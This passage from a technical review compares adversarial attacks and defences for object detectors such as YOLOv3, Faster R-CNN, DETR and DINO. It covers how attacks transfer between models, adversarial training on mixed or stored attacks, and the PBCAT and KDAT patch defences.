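Li and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily between detectors with different heads than between detectors with different backbones. The difference is clear for Faster R-CNN, where perturbations from FCOS do 83 percent as much damage as Faster R-CNN's own, while those from the ResNet-50 detectors do about 60 percent. For DN-DETR, the difference is two points at most, so an attacker gains little by guessing the right backbone.

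This is probably because these attacks work mainly by corrupting backbone features. The backbones of the three ResNet-50 detectors start from the same adversarially pre-trained weights and stay close to them, so a pattern that corrupts the features in one will probably corrupt them similarly in the other two. The ConvNeXt-T weights come from a different pre-training procedure, so the last column reflects a change in both architecture and weights.

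Whether an attack transfers between detectors may well depend more on their weights than on their architecture. Winter and colleagues used an attack from the TOG suite on one implementation of YOLOv3 and lowered its AP50 from 78.7 to 1.9. The same images lowered the AP50 of another YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.8 to 59.5. These detectors had no defence, and their image processing may have differed too, but sharing an architecture was not enough for the attack to transfer well.

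Attackers can improve their chances by computing one perturbation on several substitute detectors at once. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly combined detectors with different heads, and their results suggest that combining detectors with different backbones would work better.

### Seven undefended detectors

Winter and colleagues ran a broader transfer test on seven undefended detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC 2007. Four were YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR. The other three were YOLOX, a newer single-stage detector without anchors; Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, with a Swin-T transformer backbone; and DINO with Swin-L, a larger transformer backbone.

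The four attacks find their perturbations in different ways:

- CAA attacks YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together and uses knowledge of which objects tend to appear together to change labels.
- EBAD also combines these two detectors, but repeatedly checks the loss of a chosen victim and adjusts how much each detector contributes.
- OSFD uses one detector, suppressing its most important features and amplifying those around them.
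- Phantom Sponges computes a single perturbation on YOLOv3 and adds it to every image.

The next table shows what percentage of its clean AP50 each detector lost. The EBAD column uses YOLOv3 as the victim, and each OSFD column is labeled with the detector that Winter and colleagues used to compute the perturbation.

| Detector | Backbone | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
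|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
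| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN damage FCOS and DETR about as much as they damage Faster R-CNN itself. All three detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone but very different heads. The two YOLO detectors, which have other backbones, lose about 70 percent. This agrees with the transfer results for adversarially trained detectors.

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to modern transformer-based ones such as DINO. The table supports this for DINO but not for all DETR-style detectors, since DETR loses around 90 percent under every version of OSFD. A transformer backbone isn't enough protection either, since Mask R-CNN has one and still loses 78 to 86 percent to perturbations from convolutional detectors.

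DINO differs from the others in several ways at once, including a much larger backbone and the highest clean AP50 (89.6). None of the attacks used it as a source, which Winter and colleagues accept as part of the explanation. None used YOLOX as a source either, and it loses only 11 to 12 percent under CAA and EBAD although it is convolutional.

Their separate location and classification scores show that mislabelling transfers less well than other damage. EBAD images fitted to YOLOv3 reduced that detector's location score by 19.5 percent and its classification score by 51.0 percent. The same images reduced DETR's location score by about as much (20.1 percent) but its classification score by less (34.3 percent). Making a detector confuse two particular classes probably depends on finer details of its weights than making it detect objects where there are none.

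Phantom Sponges is designed to overload NMS, which DETR doesn't have, yet it reduced DETR's AP50 slightly more than that of YOLOv3, the attack's source model. The phantom objects evidently cause errors even without NMS.

### Why weak transfer does not show robustness

The result of a transfer test depends on how vulnerable the target is and how closely the substitute resembles it. DINO's high scores could come entirely from a poor match with the substitute. An attacker who has the detector's weights needs no substitute, and AFOG was effective against a DINO that also used Swin-L.

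Even resizing an image can make an attack fail. When Winter and colleagues tried AFOG on DETR, AP50 was 13.2 at the image size the attack had used and 66.6 after they resized the images to their original dimensions. They left AFOG out of their benchmark because they wanted attacks that survive such changes. DETR was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the resizing. An attacker who knows about the resizing can include it when computing the gradient, as attackers do with a defence's other processing steps.

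### Training on a mix of attacks

Winter and colleagues then adversarially trained two of the seven detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They did not train DETR, DINO or any other transformer detector, so their training results provide no evidence about one-to-one matching.

Both detectors started from COCO weights and were trained on attacked versions of the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images, YOLOv3 for 50 epochs and Faster R-CNN for 20. The researchers generated these images once, before training. A mixed training set includes only one attacked version of each photograph, so it has no more images than a set made with a single attack.

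The table gives AP50 for selected training sets. CAA is set to strength 30 here and EBAD to 50, which visibly distorts images. The mix contains 75 percent OSFD images and 25 percent EBAD images.

| Detector | Training images | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| YOLOv3 | CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
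| YOLOv3 | EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| YOLOv3 | OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| YOLOv3 | Mix | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Clean | 80.4 | 8.0 | 30.2 | 3.6 | 65.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | CAA | 76.9 | 70.3 | 59.0 | 38.0 | 70.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | EBAD | 74.9 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 33.7 | 67.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | OSFD | 74.5 | 65.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Mix | 74.3 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 68.6 |

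A detector trained on one attack can remain vulnerable to another. EBAD changes labels, and detectors trained on it do poorly against OSFD, which mostly creates false detections. Detectors trained on OSFD have their lowest scores under strong EBAD. Training on the mix covers both attacks. For YOLOv3, it raises the lowest score in the row from 53.5 with the best single attack to 64.8, and for Faster R-CNN from 51.5 to 62.1.

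The mix is best overall but not in every column. For example, training on OSFD alone is slightly better against OSFD. Because the mix contains OSFD and EBAD images, CAA is a better test of robustness to new attacks. Against CAA, YOLOv3 scored 69.6 after training on the mix and 66.3 after training on CAA itself. For Faster R-CNN, the mix came within 1.5 points of training on CAA. However, CAA is not entirely unfamiliar to a detector trained on EBAD, since both attacks change labels.

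Training on CAA protected Faster R-CNN less well against OSFD than it protected YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN scored 38.0 and YOLOv3 scored 53.0. The second stage could explain the gap, but the detectors also differed in backbone and number of epochs, and each was tested on OSFD images computed on its own undefended version.

Adding clean images to the CAA training set improved clean accuracy slightly but greatly reduced robustness to OSFD. When CAA images made up a quarter of YOLOv3's training set, clean AP50 rose by 2.0 points, but AP50 under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. Much less robustness was lost when clean images were added to OSFD images. With OSFD images as a quarter of its training set, Faster R-CNN still scored 58.0 against OSFD, and its clean AP50 was 3.3 points higher than with OSFD images alone.

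### Stored attack images and fresh ones

The detectors trained on the mix lose only 4 to 9 points under OSFD, while the best Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC loses more than 37 points under Li, Chen and Hu's 20-step attack. The attacks differ, but much of this gap probably comes from how the two groups ran them.

Training on stored images solves an easier problem than full adversarial training:

min over θ of the average over images of L_det(f_θ(x + δ₀), y)

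Here δ₀ is the perturbation that fooled the undefended detector. It never changes, so training has no inner maximization and the attacked photographs work like data augmentation, as in Canady and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose a stored perturbation hides the pedestrian by brightening a certain pattern of pixels. After a few epochs, the detector finds the pedestrian despite the pattern. But its changed weights also change the gradient, so an attack that follows the new gradient may darken some of those pixels instead, producing an image that training has never included.

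Researchers store attacks like these because they take so long to compute. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image on one graphics card, so attacking the roughly 5,000 training images takes about 61 hours. Repeating this for each of YOLOv3's 50 epochs would take more than four months.

Winter and colleagues computed most of their test images with full access to the detector before its adversarial training, and they report no attack on the weights that training produced. Their scores therefore measure resistance to images that fooled an earlier version of the detector, which is useful if attackers never get access to the new one. The scores don't show what an attacker could do with the new weights, and the improvement from mixing attacks might be smaller or absent against attacks computed on those weights.

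### Training on patches and faint changes together

A patch attack makes a large, obvious change to one area of the image, such as a square on a person's chest. Attackers can print patches, which makes them a more practical threat to a camera than a faint change to every pixel.

Li, Zhu and colleagues designed PBCAT to protect against patches as well as patterned clothing. It adds two perturbations to each training image:

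δ = Apply(δ_p ⊙ M, x) + δ_g

The faint part, δ_g, covers the whole image and changes each pixel value by at most 4. The patch part, δ_p, can change values by up to 64 in Faster R-CNN training. M is a mask of zeros and ones that selects where the patch appears.

For the car in the street photograph, the steps are:

1. With a probability of one half, give the car a patch. Its side is about 0.28 times the diagonal of the car's box, or 63 pixels, and its position is random but usually near the centre.
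2. Divide the square into 64 smaller squares and measure the average size of the loss gradient in each.
3. Keep the 32 squares with the largest gradients, which cover about a tenth of the car's box.
4. Run the detector on the altered image and use one backward pass to update the weights and both perturbations, as in free adversarial training.

The random position matters because the detector could locate the box from a patch that always sat in the same place within it. Selecting squares by their gradient replaces a compute-heavy search for the best patch position. PBCAT also updates its perturbations throughout training, unlike the stored attacks above.

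Li, Zhu and colleagues trained detectors on COCO and tested them mainly on detecting people. They computed each adversarial patch and clothing pattern against the detector being tested, including its defence. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN after different forms of training.

| Training perturbation | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
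| Faint whole-image changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected squares and faint changes (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did not protect against patches. Training on both patches and faint changes did, but it scored lower against clothing than training on faint changes alone. Only the gradient-based selection improved all three. This may be because 32 scattered squares look more like patterned cloth than one solid patch does. The choice of squares also matters, since choosing half of them at random scored only 14.2 against the repeating texture.

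Faster R-CNN lost little accuracy on clean images. Its AP50 fell from 96.2 to 95.4 on ordinary photographs of people and rose from 86.4 to 92.5 on the rendered scenes used for the clothing tests. Finding people in these images is much easier than COCO's full 80-class task, for which the paper reports no clean score.

The same Faster R-CNN was also tested on two kinds of patch computed on an undefended detector, and scored 90.9 and 86.3. It scored 77.6 against patches computed on its own weights. The attack methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is consistent with the idea that tests using attacks taken from another detector or stored in advance overstate robustness.

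### FCOS and DN-DETR under the same patch training

Li, Zhu and colleagues also trained FCOS and DN-DETR, but with smaller patches and a maximum patch change of 32 instead of 64, so these two detectors can be compared with each other but not fairly with Faster R-CNN. In the table, the first attack puts patches on all kinds of objects in COCO, and the other three target people.

| Detector | Training perturbation | COCO patches | Patch on people | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
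|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | None | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Faint changes | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | None | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Faint changes | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Adversarial training on faint changes to images made FCOS much worse against patches on people, lowering its AP50 from 53.9 to 29.9. Making a detector robust to one kind of attack can therefore make it more vulnerable to another, and a test using only the training attack would miss this.

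After training with PBCAT, neither FCOS nor DN-DETR is better overall. They score within two points of each other for patches on people, but FCOS leads by 38 points against the repeating texture and DN-DETR leads by 31 against camouflage. These large, opposite gaps suggest that the attack pattern matters more than any general strength of either design.

The patches also transfer unevenly between the three detectors, even though all three have the same type of backbone. FCOS scores 58.0 against patches computed on itself but about 80 against patches computed on Faster R-CNN or DN-DETR. DN-DETR scores 56.3 against its own patches and 59.9 against those computed on FCOS. Sharing a type of backbone may help an attacker less with patches than with whole-image perturbations, at least when the target is FCOS.

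### Learning from an undefended copy

Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, in *KDAT* (2025), took a different approach and tried to make patched images produce the same internal results as clean ones. Their method copies a trained detector. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and processes clean images. The other, the student, learns from both clean and patched versions. The student minimizes four weighted losses:

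L = α₁L_OD + α₂L_FM + α₃L_CLS + α₄L_FA

- L_OD is the normal detection loss against the true boxes and labels.
- L_FM compares features, taken after the encoder in DETR and from the region proposal stage in Faster R-CNN. For a patched image, the teacher receives the clean image with a black square in place of the patch, so the student learns to ignore that area rather than guess what is behind it.
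- L_CLS compares the class probabilities that the two copies give to the same area.
- L_FA depends on the design. It compares objectness scores in Faster R-CNN and the decoder's output in DETR.

The last loss could help with DETR's changing pairings because it gives the decoder a target that doesn't depend on matching, but its measured benefit was small. Removing it lowered DETR's average AP50 from 45.7 to 45.2 on patched images and from 58.4 to 57.1 on clean images.

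Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues fine-tuned both detectors on only 200 COCO images with stored patches. For the results below, they used only one attack, DPatch, in training. The arrows show AP50 before and after KDAT.

| Detector | Test attack | Clean images | Patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | DPatch | 58.9 → 61.3 | 35.2 → 50.1 |
| DETR | Google's adversarial patch | 54.8 → 57.9 | 31.0 → 43.5 |
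| DETR | PGD within a patch | 53.4 → 55.9 | 32.7 → 43.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | DPatch | 48.3 → 50.6 | 22.9 → 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Google's adversarial patch | 51.9 → 50.1 | 16.4 → 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PGD within a patch | 49.6 → 52.0 | 22.3 → 34.3 |

Both designs gain about 13 points on average on patched images, and the protection extends to the two attacks not used in training. Clean AP50 improves in five of the six tests, which is unusual for a defence and fits the idea that training on stored images acts as data augmentation. The absolute scores can't be used to rank the two designs, because each detector was tested only on images that had fooled its own undefended version.

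KDAT also worked on photographs of printed patches in a shop. It raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 on attacked images from 56.8 to 78.8, although the test set had only 30 such images. The detector's score on clean images fell slightly, from 96.9 to 95.6.

The protection largely disappears when the attacker computes a new patch on the defended detector. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues did this for 100 images, increasing the number of steps until the patch worked. Successful attacks needed an average of 351 steps instead of 325 on Faster R-CNN and 426 instead of 384 on DETR, only about a tenth more computation. This is the most direct evidence here that, for both designs, training on stored attacks may do little against an attacker who has the new weights.

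### Can a patch affect distant objects?

A patch on a billboard might hide a pedestrian on the other side of the street. It could do so through different mechanisms in two-stage, single-stage and transformer detectors.

In every detector with a convolutional backbone, wide receptive fields let pixels well outside a pedestrian's box affect the features inside it. A receptive field is the part of the image that can influence one cell of a feature map, and it grows with each layer. Where cells are 32 pixels apart, a single 3×3 convolution extends it by 32 pixels in every direction.

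Researchers have tested YOLOv2, an early single-stage detector, against patches placed away from the object. Winter and colleagues describe an attack that hides objects from the detector with a patch that doesn't overlap them, and a defence that trains detectors to rely less on an object's surroundings. In a comparison by Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, a defence of this kind raised AP50 on patched images by 4 to 8 points for DETR and about 6 for Faster R-CNN. An object's surroundings may therefore matter in both designs, but these scores don't separate patches on an object from patches beside it.

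A patch outside a pedestrian's proposals could still affect whether Faster R-CNN detects the pedestrian. Region pooling gives the second stage only the features inside each proposal, but the receptive fields of those features extend beyond it, so the patch could change them. The patch could also produce many high-scoring proposals around itself and push the pedestrian's proposals out of the best 300, although NMS would limit this effect by deleting many of the crowded boxes. The tests of DPatch and other patches on Faster R-CNN measure the final detections, so they do not show whether the proposals or the pooled features were responsible.

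A patch can affect distant parts of the image most directly in DETR, because its encoder uses global attention. A patch 64 pixels wide covers about four of the encoder's 600 cells. If one of them gets an attention score of 8 from every other cell and all remaining scores are 0, it receives 83 percent of the weight, because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. The attention output for every cell then comes mostly from the patch. Yahn and colleagues observed attention patterns breaking down in DETR, but under a perturbation that covered the whole image. KDAT's results confirm that patches fool DETR but don't show how far from the patch the errors occur.

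PBCAT's tests can't answer this question either, because they put each patch or pattern on the object it is meant to hide. Its three detectors share a backbone, so they would still be a good starting point. Moving a patch away from a pedestrian in steps, and recomputing it for each detector at every distance, would show how far the patch's influence reaches in each design.
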